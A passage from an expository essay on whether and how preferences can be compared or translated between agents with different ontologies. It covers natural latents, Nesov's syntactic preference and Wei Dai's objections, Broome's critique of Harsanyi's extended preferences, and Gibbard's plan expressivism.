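To see why this guarantees a translation, suppose a human and a machine assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe about the two coils. The human's latent variable is the metal, which either coil reveals. The machine has some other latent variable that makes the coils independent. If the machine's variable left the metal uncertain, we could still learn the metal of one coil by looking at the other. The coils would then not be independent, so the machine's variable must determine the metal. If both agents' variables meet both conditions, each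 determines the other, and the human's "copper" has an exact counterpart in the machine's model. The spirit's mood fails the redundancy condition because nothing the agent observes reveals it.

According to *Natural Latents*, an exact natural latent exists only when the observable things share some definite feature, like the metal, and are independent once we know it. Suppose two doctors each judge half their patients to be ill, and agree about 80% of them. Every combination of verdicts sometimes occurs, so neither verdict determines any feature of the other. One learner might suppose that each doctor is independently right about 89% of the time, and another that the first doctor is always right and the second is right 80% of the time. Both hypotheses predict the same frequencies for the combinations of verdicts.

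Suppose the first doctor says a patient is ill and the second says he is well. One learner thinks the patient is equally likely to be ill or well, while the other is certain he is ill. Both learners want patients to be well, but they may disagree about whether to treat him, and no number of further verdicts from these two doctors would show which learner is right.

More kinds of evidence can help. If a hundred doctors were each independently right 89% of the time, one could almost certainly tell from any fifty of their verdicts whether a patient was ill. Illness would then be an approximate natural latent, like most of the interesting ones in practice. The temperature of a gas is another example. One can estimate it closely from either of two distant regions, and once it is known, the particles in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

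The theorem gives conditions under which translation must be possible, but it doesn't show that the things people value meet them. Trees and temperature probably do, at least roughly. It is less clear whether fairness or dignity does. Whether trained neural networks come to represent the same things is a separate, empirical question.

### Concepts that rest on a mistake

People may also agree on a concept because they all make the same mistake. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that manipulation is such a concept. In his view, we intuitively treat a person's will as a cause that nothing else caused. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. But what people want always has earlier causes, including hunger and what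 others tell them. The better a machine can predict how each remark would change what Ahmed wants, the harder it is to tell advising him from manipulating him.

A concept can still be useful when the ontology behind it is mistaken. Byrnes points out that many ideas from intuitive physics have rough counterparts in real physics, but he looks for a counterpart to manipulation and doesn't find one. Comparing what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the machine had done nothing doesn't identify manipulation, because telling her a plain truth can also change what she wants. Demski has suggested defining an agent as something whose results we can predict better than its actions. This makes agency depend on the observer's limited knowledge, as temperature arguably does. But someone brainwashed by a machine into wanting paperclips would still be an agent by this definition if she made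 a clever plan to get them.

Wentworth replies that there may be a precise concept of manipulation. Intelligent thinking divides problems into smaller ones, which wouldn't work if the part of the mind working on one problem could take over the parts working on others. Any general intelligence may therefore need some rule against manipulation among its own parts, though Wentworth admits that this argument doesn't establish what the rule is. Byrnes answers that the brain doesn't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater before a night out keeps the night out in mind the whole time, so she won't shrink the sweater to get it dry. Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a mind, they serve a larger goal that determines what counts as interference, and a person deciding what to do with her life may not have such a goal yet.

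If Byrnes is right, two people who both want not to be manipulated share a preference in the same way as two believers who both want to save their souls. A machine with a more accurate picture of people would neither share nor oppose this preference until someone decided what should count as manipulation.

### Wei Dai's two suggestions

Vladimir Nesov would avoid the ontology problem by ranking an agent's possible strategies instead of outcomes. In reply, Wei Dai suggested two ways to deal with the problem. We could find out how people translate their preferences from one ontology to another and program a machine to do the same, or we could work out the correct ontology and translate our preferences into it.

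To copy people's method, we would need to know that they have one that works, and Wei Dai himself has doubts about this. He thinks that people who learn physics mostly keep their old concepts and add a few formulas for special purposes, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. That works in ordinary life, but it would be little help in ranking outcomes where one person has a vast number of copies or several minds have merged. He also allows that there may be no principled translation. And if people's methods differ, Ruth and another former believer could start with the same ranking and end up with different ones, so we would have to decide whose method the machine should copy.

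The correct ontology would give all agents a common language. Comparing ten agents would then take ten translations, one per agent, instead of 45, one per pair. But we would have to know that the ontology was correct, and, as *ontology identification* points out, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. Wei Dai's candidate is the collection of all mathematical structures, which he thinks may be all there is to reality. He says making this idea precise seems really hard, but he sees no reason it should be impossible.

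Even then, we would have to choose how to translate each agent's preferences. A complete and correct physics might well include the current in the coil, but we couldn't work out from it whether an agent that had wanted the spirit to be content should now prefer the current to flow clockwise or anticlockwise, or not care.

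## Defining a preference by what should be done in each epistemic state

Wei Dai suggested keeping preferences about the world and finding a way to translate them. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, proposed a way to compare preferences without describing the world.

Nesov's definition is roughly that two agents have the same preference if they agree about what should be done or thought in each epistemic state. He gave it in the comments under *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, a LessWrong post about how machines might misread the goals people give them. The commenter whpearson had asked whether a religious person with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and arrange to have his body frozen in the hope of later revival. If he couldn't, a fixed preference seemed bad to have. Nesov answered that a preference is what someone would want on reflection,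 with unlimited computing power, and that this may differ from what they now believe they want.

On this definition, Ruth can keep the same preference when she stops believing in souls. Her epistemic state changes, but her preference already specifies what should be done in both states. If a man is dying, it might specify sending for a priest while she believes in souls and making him comfortable once she doesn't.

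Agents with the same preference can act differently. Nesov says they work on the same problem but may not solve it in the same way. The rival maximiser with faulty arithmetic is an example, because it sometimes picks worse plans but would reject them on reflection.

### Copying a preference without understanding it

Nesov wanted a definition that would help build a "friendly" artificial intelligence, one that keeps acting on human preferences however capable it becomes. He thinks people understand their own goals very poorly, but designers wouldn't have to wait for a better understanding if a machine could duplicate a human preference without one.

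His analogy is software that translates programs from one machine language into another. The translator needs a correct rule for each instruction, but it needs no information about whether the program plays chess or calculates taxes. The translated program will still do exactly what the original did.

Another commenter, rwallace, objected that nobody gets a complex system right without testing it on progressively harder cases. Nesov replied that small tests can be enough for a translator, since it handles one operation at a time. He conceded that translators usually fail because nobody has specified correctly and clearly what the two languages do. This matters for the analogy because a programmer can look up what an instruction does, but no manual for the human mind lists what a copy must preserve.

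rwallace also doubted that people have preferences of the kind Nesov described. People choose inconsistently, refuse to do some things on ethical grounds, and seek out arguments and company that will change what they want. Nesov answered that we can still ask whether it is good that we choose inconsistently, and that by "preference" he means judgements of this sort. rwallace gave the example of preferring that people not die, but being unwilling to force anyone to live who had chosen to die. This is no problem for Nesov, because a verdict can depend on what the other person has chosen.

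A further remark by rwallace, that a person may have no single ranking of all outcomes, is harder to deal with because Nesov's definition seems to require a verdict in every state. If two people have no verdict about some state, we could say either that they agree about it or that the definition doesn't apply to them.

### One verdict for each judge and each state

When whpearson asked whether an epistemic state includes knowledge of one's goals, Nesov said that it includes everything the agent is as a mind. This led whpearson to object that all agents would then have the same preference, because a human in the maximiser's epistemic state would want to make paperclips, and the maximiser in the human's epistemic state would want what the human wants.

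Nesov replied that the human and the maximiser disagree about what the maximiser should do in the maximiser's state.

Let J(judge, state) be what the judge thinks an agent in that state should do. Suppose the human and the maximiser each have a coil of wire, and both know that the hospital needs one.

| Reading | Judge | In the human's state | In the maximiser's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's | Human | Donate | Donate |
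| Nesov's | Maximiser | Bend | Bend |
| whpearson's | Human | Donate | Bend |
| whpearson's | Maximiser | Donate | Bend |

On whpearson's reading, the judge defers to whoever is in the state. All judges then give the same verdicts, so no two agents could have different preferences. On Nesov's reading, the judge's own preference stays fixed while the state varies, and the human and the maximiser disagree about both states.

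People often make judgements of the kind Nesov needs. A sober driver can think that she should hand over her car keys if she gets drunk, even though she knows that she would then want to keep them. If we replaced her verdict with the one she would give when drunk, we would lose the judgement that led her to give the keys to a friend beforehand. (Some economists have reasoned much as whpearson did about extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another.)

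The two commenters also tried to write the definition as a formula. In the notation above, whpearson proposed that A and B have the same preference if J(A, s) = J(B, s) for every state s of every agent. whpearson pointed out that two people can roughly agree about what a dog should do, given what the dog knows. Nesov first suggested comparing only A's verdict about A with B's verdict about B, but this leaves out the human's verdict about the maximiser's state, which his answer about the maximiser relies on. He later accepted whpearson's version as an informal explanation and said that the technical statement still needed work.

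Nesov's formula has another problem if each verdict is a single action. Suppose the maximiser has heard that the hospital will give ten coils for one, but its exact copy hasn't. The maximiser should hand over its coil and the copy should bend its own, so the formula would give them different preferences. We can avoid this by treating each verdict as a whole policy.

### What the judge adds

One way to define J(judge, state) is as the action with the highest expected utility, where the probabilities come from the state and the utilities come from the judge. The judge then has a role even if the state already includes the maximiser's goals.

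Suppose the maximiser has heard a false report that the hospital has repaired its generator, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the hospital still needs wire. The human knows that the hospital does still need it. The human assigns 10 to the hospital getting a coil it needs, 1 to the coil staying in a drawer, and 0 to bending the coil or giving it to a hospital that has no use for it.

| Action | Utility to the human, in the human's state | Utility to the human, in the maximiser's state |
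|---|---|---|
| Donate the coil | 10 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Keep it in a drawer | 1 | 1 |
| Bend it | 0 | 0 |

The human's verdict is "donate" in the human's epistemic state and "keep" in the maximiser's. The human's preference is the same in both states, and only the information differs. The maximiser's verdict is "bend" in both states.

On this account, the maximiser's goals are still part of its state, but the human treats them as facts about the machine and doesn't adopt them. They can affect the human's verdict on what the machine should do. For example, if the machine has a strong urge to bend wire, the human may think it should first unplug its bending arm.

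This answers whpearson only if "should" means "should, by the judge's own standards", and then the definition explains the judge's verdicts by a preference the judge must already have. If "should" means "should, given the goals of the agent in that state", the human will agree that the maximiser should bend its wire, and all agents share a preference again.

A test of whether two preferences are the same can take this for granted, just as we can check whether two sticks are equally long by laying them side by side, without defining length. But someone who wants to copy a preference into a machine has to find it first, and the test doesn't help with that. The calculation above also requires separating the agent's beliefs from its goals, but Nesov's notion of an epistemic state combines them.

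whpearson raised one more problem, that someone with a simple or mistaken ontology might have to judge someone with a better one. Before she loses her faith, Ruth may have to say what the nurse should do in the nurse's state, which contains no belief in souls. Nesov replied that programs don't differ in ontology, because each works only with its own computations.

### Ontological boxing and syntactic preference

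In 2010, Nesov explained this idea further in another LessWrong discussion. In what he calls ontological boxing, he treats the agent as software running on an ordinary computer and ignores any physics outside it. This requires a sharp boundary around the agent, which a living brain doesn't have, because events too small to count as thinking can affect what it computes. In the pseudofriendliness thread, he says a computer emulation of a whole spaceship would be enough. The preference would then be about what should be done on the ship, given each state of the ship.

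Once the agent is in its box, it has a set of possible strategies (Nesov's word for policies). A syntactic preference is an order on these strategies, defined without reference to the outside world.

For example, suppose a program receives a single input, which is 0 or 1, and responds with a single output, which is also 0 or 1. It has four possible strategies, and its syntactic preference might rank them like this:

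| Rank | Strategy | Output if the input is 0 | Output if the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the input | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Always output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Always output 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Reverse the input | 1 | 0 |

We can then interpret the ranking by connecting the program to a world. Suppose an input of 1 means the hospital has asked for wire, and an output of 1 opens a hatch and delivers some. The best strategy is to deliver wire exactly when the hospital asks, and the worst is to deliver it only when the hospital hasn't asked. Nesov would place the agent in every possible "world program" in this way. Each strategy then corresponds to a set of outcomes, one for each world program, so the order on strategies becomes an order on these sets. We don't have to decide which of these programs, if any, is the real world.

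But the same ranking also fits a machine for which an input of 1 means that someone has loaded a coil, and an output of 1 starts the bending arm. The two programs have the same syntactic preference, even though one supplies a hospital and the other makes paperclips. A person's inputs carry far more evidence about the outside world, so a strategy for a whole human life could hardly fit two such different situations by accident. Still, we can't compare the syntactic preferences of a human and a maximiser until we decide which of the maximiser's inputs and outputs correspond to the human's. De Blanc's maps between ontologies have the same limitation.

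Nesov says that a machine with our syntactic preference would want to perform the same actions as we would, and that it would affect the world as if it shared our preferences about the world. This is most plausible if the machine takes over a person's own inputs and outputs. If it has a camera and a bending arm instead, someone has to work out what the person's preference implies for the machine.

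### Why a preference is more than a strategy

Wei Dai asked how such a machine would make us better off. It seemed to him that the machine would just build exact simulations of us, who would then build another machine to find out what they wanted, and so on. Nesov replied that the machine would use people's preference to look for better strategies than the ones they have found, rather than do what they do, and would keep the preference from drifting.

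Suppose the best strategy a person has found is to always output 1. A machine with the ranking above would find that copying the input is better. If it had only a copy of the person's strategy, it would keep outputting 1. Nesov describes syntactic preference as something from which an agent can compute a strategy, with more computation giving better strategies.

We can't infer the ranking from a single strategy. There are 24 ways to order four strategies without ties, and if the person may be making a mistake, always outputting 1 is compatible with all of them. Even if we know that this strategy is her favourite, there are six ways to order the other three. Nesov therefore suspects that we have to look at how an agent computes its behaviour to find out what it prefers, though once we have the ranking, we can state it entirely in terms of strategies.

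A planner and a lookup table that choose the same actions have the same strategy. Unlike the behaviourists, Nesov can still say that they differ in preference, or that the table has none.

### Preference as a definition of utility

Nesov developed a more formal version in two posts on what he calls ambient control. His *Ambient Decision Theory* describes the underlying theory as a variant of updateless decision theory that uses first-order logic. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent infers for itself how outcomes depend on its decision.

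A decision problem usually comes with a function that gives an outcome for each action. In the first post, *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov argues that the agent should have to work out this function itself. He gives it only two programs, one for the agent and one for the world, and neither takes input. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly argues that an agent that is part of its environment can't treat the environment as a function it acts on from outside.

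His example is Newcomb's problem. One box always contains 1,000. A second box contains 1,000,000 if a predictor has concluded that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it has concluded that the agent will take both. The world program runs the predictor, fills the second box, runs the agent and adds up what it gets. The predictor's code computes the same answer as the agent's but may look completely different, so the agent can't find all the places where its decision matters just by searching for its own code. It has to prove things about the world program, such as this:

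- If the agent takes one box, the world program returns 1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it returns 1,000.

Nesov calls a statement of this kind a moral argument, because proving it justifies an action. In this case the agent takes one box. It never takes both, so the second line is true only because its condition is false. The agent can't tell which line has the false condition before it decides.

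In the second post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov replaces the programs with definitions in a formal theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. A is the action the agent actually takes, and U is the utility it actually gets. Each is a single fixed value. The agent's preference is the definition of U.

The preference has to be the definition of U, not its value. Suppose the agent takes one box, so that U is 1,000,000. A second definition that sets U equal to 1,000,000 gives the same value. But the agent can prove from the original definition that taking both boxes would leave it with 1,000. It can prove from the second only that U is 1,000,000 whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose one action over the other.

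We can describe the human and the maximiser in the same way. The human's definition makes U equal to 10 if the hospital gets the coil and 0 otherwise, while the maximiser's makes U equal to the number of paperclips. If a coil makes 100 paperclips, they can prove the following:

| Agent | If it donates | If it bends |
|---|---|---|
| Human | U = 10 | U = 0 |
| Maximiser | U = 0 | U = 100 |

Each row is a utility function over actions, which the agent has worked out from separate definitions of its action and its utility. After proving these statements, the agent no longer needs the original definition of U, because the statements and the definition of its action determine U just as well.

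Suppose an agent reasoning about itself like this could prove, while still deliberating, that it will take both boxes. Anything follows from a false condition, so it could prove that taking one box would earn it a hundred billion. It would then take one box, contradicting its earlier proof. A consistent agent therefore can't prove what it will do while it still has time to reason further. Nesov lists making this time limit precise as an open problem.

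It is also unclear when two definitions express the same preference. One commenter suggested that a preference is better captured by the function a program computes than by the program itself, because many programs compute the same function, and an agent with limited resources may be able to prove more about one of them than about another. Nesov replied that the program defines a single value and that it matters how it does so, but he didn't say how much two definitions can differ before they express different preferences. Under his earlier test, they would express the same preference if they lead to the same verdict in every state on reflection. But he expected that no general procedure could decide whether two agents pass such a test.

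In the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov says that a formal agent can learn more about its preference only by working out what the definition implies, not from observation. If Ruth has a preference in this sense, its definition must already cover what she should do if there are no souls. Neither post explains how to get such a definition from a person.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a 2010 discussion, Wei Dai raised this problem and two others about syntactic preference. His candidate for the correct ontology is the collection of all mathematical structures, and he thinks his preferences depend on exactly what that collection contains. He asked what would happen if someone tried to extract those preferences before he had settled that question.

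Nesov answered that the machine would pursue the question the way Wei Dai would. His rule is to "be lazy" and leave to the machine any problem it could solve once built. Its designers don't have to compute a person's preference in advance, as long as they can specify the process by which the person would discover it. Elsewhere, Nesov objected to the idea of a preference over all mathematical structures, because any foundation for mathematics covers only part of what people could invent.

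This is a good answer if the process leads to one result. But someone who thinks for years about the nature of reality may reach different conclusions depending on which arguments he hears first. In that case the process gives him several possible preferences, and we would need a further reason to call one of them his.

Wei Dai's second objection was that an agent's behaviour reflects its mistakes as well as its preferences. It may act as it does because of a hardware fault, a software bug or too little time to think. If a fault makes the program with one input always output 1, we need some way to tell that it doesn't prefer to do so.

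Nesov replied that human preferences are largely about consequences in the world, and that an agent with such preferences will look after its hardware because faults lead to bad consequences. Its syntactic preference doesn't need to mention hardware for this to happen. This explains how an agent with the right preference would deal with a fault, but not how to avoid copying the fault as part of the preference. A machine that had copied the fault might try to preserve it. Requiring the agent to reflect would remove mistakes, but we would still have to say which changes correct an agent's judgement and which give it a new preference. Nesov's replies don't answer this objection.

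They also leave open how to extract a syntactic preference from a program. Wei Dai said he had even fewer ideas about this than about translating preferences between ontologies, and asked why it should be easier than writing our preferences down ourselves. Nesov said his ideas were too vague to be worth sharing and he wasn't confident the approach would lead anywhere, but it was the best one he knew. He thought it was at least reasonably clear what programs and strategies are, but not what "all mathematical structures" are. He ruled out writing preferences down by hand because human values are too complex.

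Wei Dai accepted that human values are complex but denied that this settles the matter. He imagined a person with the full range of human values who would give up all but one of them to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine with that one simple goal would give this person what he most wanted. Nesov asked how anyone could find out that a simplified goal was good enough without a more precise judge of values than a human being.

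The same question applies to a goal that a program has extracted automatically. In the *pseudofriendliness* thread, Nesov says that people don't know what their preference is and wouldn't recognise it if they saw it. They couldn't check the result, so they would have to trust the method, as a programmer trusts a translator that handles each instruction correctly. Showing that a method deserved this trust would require an exact account of what it had to preserve, and Nesov had only a rough one.

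## Whether everyone would share one preference in the same position

whpearson thought that any two agents would want the same thing if they were in the same epistemic state. Several economists reached a similar conclusion about people by another route. They held that if we describe each alternative fully enough, including the character and history of the person living it, everyone will rank the alternatives in the same order.

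### The argument for one common preference

The economists' claim is about extended preferences. An ordinary preference might rank eating meat above eating fish, while an extended preference might rank being a meat-lover who gets meat above being a fish-lover who gets fish.

Economists hoped to use extended preferences to compare people's well-being. Many held that one alternative is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it, and that preferences are our only evidence about well-being. The ordinary preferences of a miner and a clerk are evidence about their own lives, but they don't show which of the two is better off. If everyone had an extended preference for being the clerk with a cold over being the miner with a broken leg, an economist could say that the clerk is better off.

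John Harsanyi and Serge-Christophe Kolm argued that everyone must agree about such comparisons. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, examines their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If two people have different preferences, something about them causes the difference, such as their upbringing or their age.
2. We can include every such cause in the alternatives that they rank.
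3. Nothing then remains that could make them rank the alternatives differently.
4. So everyone has the same extended preferences.

Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure and another prefers a quiet life. Harsanyi would say that the alternatives aren't fully described. Once we add a taste for adventure to the first life and a taste for quiet to the second, along with whatever produced those tastes, he expects the two people to agree. Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested that everyone should have the same utility function if we count the ability to enjoy wine as one of the goods, along with the wine itself.

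George Stigler and Gary Becker made a similar claim in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable and much the same from person to person, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and acquired skills. On their account, a person who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of each hour of it, so she listens more, though her underlying tastes are the same as anyone else's.

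### Causes and objects of preference

Broome finds the mistake in the third step. Including a cause of someone's preference among the alternatives she ranks doesn't stop it from affecting her preference. For example, he would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and working conditions, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now if he were a financial adviser, but he ranks the two lives by his present values. He expects a financial adviser to rank them the other way round.

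The mistake is easier to see in a formula. Suppose a woman's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on her age, t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

The older she is, the more weight she gives to comfort. The semicolon separates the things she is ranking from the cause of her ranking. Another function represents the same preferences:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

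V is U multiplied by 100/t, which is a fixed positive number at any given age, so at each age the two functions rank all combinations of comfort and excitement alike. Now take a life with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, using logarithms to base 10:

| | At age 30 | At age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| V | 4.3 | 2.4 |

The functions U and V represent how she ranks comfort and excitement at each age, not how she ranks the ages. So it doesn't follow from U that she would rather be 70, or from V that she would rather be 30.

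Broome finds this error in a model of addiction that Menahem Yaari published in 1978. In a simplified version, a drinker's utility tomorrow is today's whisky times tomorrow's whisky, plus tomorrow's bread. This utility rises with today's whisky, and Yaari assumed that the rise is good for the drinker. But dividing the utility function by today's whisky gives another function that represents the same preferences about tomorrow's whisky and bread, and this second function falls as today's whisky rises.

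The error is harder to spot when a cause of someone's preferences is also something she has preferences about. Suppose comfort is addictive, so the weight a woman gives to comfort depends on how much of it she has rather than on her age. When she has 60 units, she prefers a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. When she has 40 units of comfort, she prefers the second life. Scoring each life with the weights she would have while living it can't tell us which she prefers overall, because functions that represent her preferences equally well give different results. With U, the two lives score the same. If we first multiply U by the amount of comfort she has, the first life scores higher, and if we divide by that amount, the second does.

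Harsanyi makes the same mistake about whole lives. If we knew every cause of people's preferences, we could write one function that was correct for everyone, but it would contain a separate ranking of lives for each set of causes. The causes that have acted on a person determine how she ranks lives, whatever causes those lives contain.

Suppose the human and the maximiser each rank the same two lives. In one, a human wants the hospital to have wire and gives it the coil. In the other, a maximiser wants paperclips and bends the coil into 100 of them. Each description includes what the agent wants and everything that caused it to want that. The human knows that being a maximiser would cause anyone to prefer paperclips, but still ranks the maximiser's life low, because the human ranks lives by human values. The maximiser ranks that life high because of the paperclips, not because it wants to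 be a maximiser. If it counts every paperclip, it would rather be a human in a world with 101 paperclips than a maximiser in a world with 100.

Including a difference between people in the alternatives sometimes removes a disagreement. Two people may both want the pleasure of drinking wine and differ only in how well they can taste it. If the alternatives include that ability, they may well agree, because they both want the same thing. But the academic wants knowledge and the financial adviser wants an opulent life, and the human and the maximiser also want different things.

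Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's first. If Broome took on all of a financial adviser's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would remain. So that life would be exactly as good for him as for the adviser, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, everyone must have the same preference between that life and any other.

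Broome accepts this except for the link between what people prefer and what is better for them. His own preference between an adviser's life and an academic's can't make one better for the adviser than the other is for the academic. At most, rational and well-informed people would prefer whichever life is in fact better. He doubts that there is always a fact about which is better, because lives contain different sorts of goods and no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. He suspects that the argument's supporters assume that a single thing, such as happiness, makes a life good.

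### Preferring to be someone else

A human may not be able to have a preference about being a maximiser. Harsanyi pictured a spectator who compares lives by imagining herself in other people's positions. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that she can't fully identify with someone who has attributes she could not acquire without becoming a different person.

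Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, an attitude of care and concern. A sympathetic spectator doesn't have to imagine being the person whose life she is judging. On this approach, a human could compare the maximiser's life with a nurse's by caring about both, provided things can go well or badly for a maximiser. Adler also allows sympathetic spectators to have different extended preferences, and bases comparisons of well-being on the preferences of many spectators instead of one common ranking.

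Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think Adler's proposal gives up the original project of explaining comparisons of well-being by people's preferences. As they read the proposal, a spectator who compares two people's lives has a belief about which person is better off, not a preference. The project can't start from beliefs about well-being, because comparisons of well-being are what it was meant to explain.

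They also think that extended preferences make sense without this change. When Makena prefers to be Laurence, she ranks a centred world with Laurence at its centre above one with herself at its centre. Her preference isn't for the impossible state of affairs in which Makena is Laurence. She can have this preference while knowing who she is, because people can have preferences about things they know to be false. For example, a patient can prefer to be cured even if she knows that she will stay ill.

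Greaves and Lederman still conclude that extended preferences don't help us compare people's well-being. If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could read the comparisons off the shared ranking. Since people don't, we need a rule that combines their rankings into one, and two conditions on that rule seem reasonable. If a person prefers one outcome to another for herself, the first should count as better for her. And if everyone would rather be person A in one outcome than person B in another, A in the first outcome should count as better off than B in the second.

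These conditions can conflict. Suppose a restaurant will serve everyone either meat or fish, and Makena and Laurence each prefer, for themselves, that it serve meat. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Makena eating fish than Laurence eating meat, and Laurence eating fish than Makena eating meat. The two conditions then produce a circular ranking, in which Makena with meat is better off than Makena with fish, who is better off than Laurence with meat, who is better off than Laurence with fish, who is better off than Makena with meat.

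This can happen only because Makena would rather be Laurence eating fish than Laurence eating meat, although Laurence himself prefers meat. We could rule this out, as Harsanyi did, by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of his own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman reply with the example of Olga, who values an academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's. Olga might think so little of a banker's preferences that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated. In the same way, the human might prefer being a maximiser whose coil goes to the hospital to being one that gets to bend it.

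Anyone who wants to base comparisons of well-being on extended preferences then has three options, and Greaves and Lederman find all of them unattractive:

- Allow preferences like Olga's. The combined ranking will then sometimes go against what people prefer for themselves, which defeats the purpose of explaining well-being by preferences.
- Require that whenever one life is at least as good as another, every rational and fully informed person ranks it at least as high. If such people still have opposite preferences about two lives, neither life can then be better than the other, nor can they be equally good. In a whole country, someone will probably disagree about almost any pair.
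- Require rational and fully informed people to agree about everything. What Olga would prefer if she were rational then depends on what everyone else would prefer if they were rational. The account also becomes circular, because a preference is rational if it matches what is better, and what is better is whatever a rational person prefers.

We might instead compare how good outcomes are for different people by the outcomes' positions in each person's own ranking, so that one person's third-best outcome is as good for her as another's third-best is for him. Or we might treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people.

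### Plans for every position

A similar question comes up in metaethics, which studies what moral and other normative judgements are. Expressivists hold that a judgement about what someone should do expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), the philosopher Allan Gibbard took this attitude to be a plan. If Brutus thinks that Caesar should stay at home this morning, then for Gibbard, Brutus plans to stay at home if he is Caesar in Caesar's position.

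Gibbard calls a complete plan of this kind a hyperplan. It gives the permitted action or actions for every position anyone could be in, such as Caesar's when he was deciding at the Rubicon whether to march on Rome. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, explains that hyperplans relate to people's plans as possible worlds relate to their beliefs. Nobody has decided what to do in every position, so Gibbard represents a person's judgements by the set of all hyperplans consistent with those judgements.

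Suppose there are only two positions. Caesar can cross the Rubicon or turn back, and Mary can leave her marriage or stay. There are then four hyperplans, if we ignore those that permit both actions in a position. Two fit the judgement that Caesar should cross, and the other two fit the judgement that he should turn back. Someone who makes the first judgement disagrees with someone who makes the second, because no hyperplan fits both judgements. Someone who thinks only that Mary should leave disagrees with neither of them.

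Two people with the same hyperplan would pass Nesov's test, since they would agree about what should be done in every state. Dreier notes that a position includes every relevant feature of the person in it, even an angry mood, so the maximiser's position includes its desire for paperclips. The human still uses human values to plan for that position, as in Nesov's test.

Daskal (2009) explains in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that the position must also include who the person is. Suppose a man's throat is dry. Jeremy plans to take a drink if he is in the man's situation, and Alice plans not to. If each is planning only for themselves, they may agree completely, because both could think that Jeremy should drink in that situation and Alice shouldn't. Gibbard avoids this by having both plan for being that very man, so they are planning for the same position and their plans conflict.

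Without this requirement, the human and the maximiser could have the same plans. Both could accept that a human who has the machine's coil should donate it, and that a maximiser who has it should bend it. But when both must plan for being this particular maximiser, the human plans to donate the coil and the maximiser plans to bend it.

A planner might defer to the person whose position it is. In Daskal's example, Xanthippe plans what to do if she were Socrates in prison, choosing between drinking hemlock and fleeing. She could trust an idealised version of herself, who would flee, or an idealised version of Socrates, who would drink. If everyone always deferred to an idealised version of the person in the position, everyone would have the same hyperplan. This is close to the agreement that Harsanyi and Kolm expected, but it would depend on everyone adopting this policy, and the human has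 little reason to adopt it for the maximiser.

Ayars (2022), in *Deciding for Others*, objects that Gibbard still hasn't explained how people disagree. On Gibbard's account, if one person thinks that Mary should leave and another thinks that she needn't, each has a plan for what to do herself if she is Mary. Ayars compares them to two people who don't contradict each other when one says "I'm happy" and the other says "I'm not". This is a serious problem for a theory of disagreement. It matters less for a test of whether two agents have the same preference, because we can check whether their hyperplans match without deciding whether a mismatch is a disagreement.

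### Deciding for someone else

Ayars proposes that to judge that Mary should leave is to decide, for Mary, that she leave. Someone who thinks that Mary needn't leave has made a decision that permits her to stay, so the two decisions conflict directly. Ayars points out that people decide for each other in restaurants. If a diner asks a friend to choose for him and she answers "You should get the burrito", she has decided what he is to order. She doesn't have to want him to get it or help him do so, because it is his job to act on the decision.

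If only one burrito is left and the friend tells the diner to get it, then orders it for herself, the diner can reasonably complain. On Ayars's account, her two decisions are incoherent because only one of them can be carried out. On Gibbard's account, they are coherent because one is a plan for being the diner and the other is a plan for being herself, and she will never be in both positions.

Ayars counts this as an advantage of her view, but Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, argues that it is sometimes coherent to advise two people to do things they can't both do. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt, whose nursing home allows one visitor per weekend. His sister Ann knows he has booked a luxury getaway and won't visit. Bob should visit, and since he won't, Ann should. If these judgements are decisions for Bob and Ann, they are incoherent.

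One might reply that Ann should visit only if Bob doesn't. Shea answers that once we learn that Bob won't visit, we conclude that Ann should, unconditionally, and we still think that Bob should. Ayars could instead give the reply she uses in similar cases. A burglar can think that the homeowner should try to call the police and that he should try to stop her, because both can try. Ann and Bob can likewise both try to visit. But when we say that Bob should visit, we seem to mean more than that he should try.

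Gibbard can easily allow that Bob should visit and that Ann should too, because these are plans for two different positions. Shea thinks Gibbard has trouble with judgements about what two people should do jointly. Suppose the nursing home allows several visitors, but the great-aunt finds more than one overwhelming. It may still be true that Ann should visit and that Bob should visit, but it is false that they should visit together. Gibbard would have to explain this last judgement as a plan for some position, and nobody is in the position of being both Ann and Bob.

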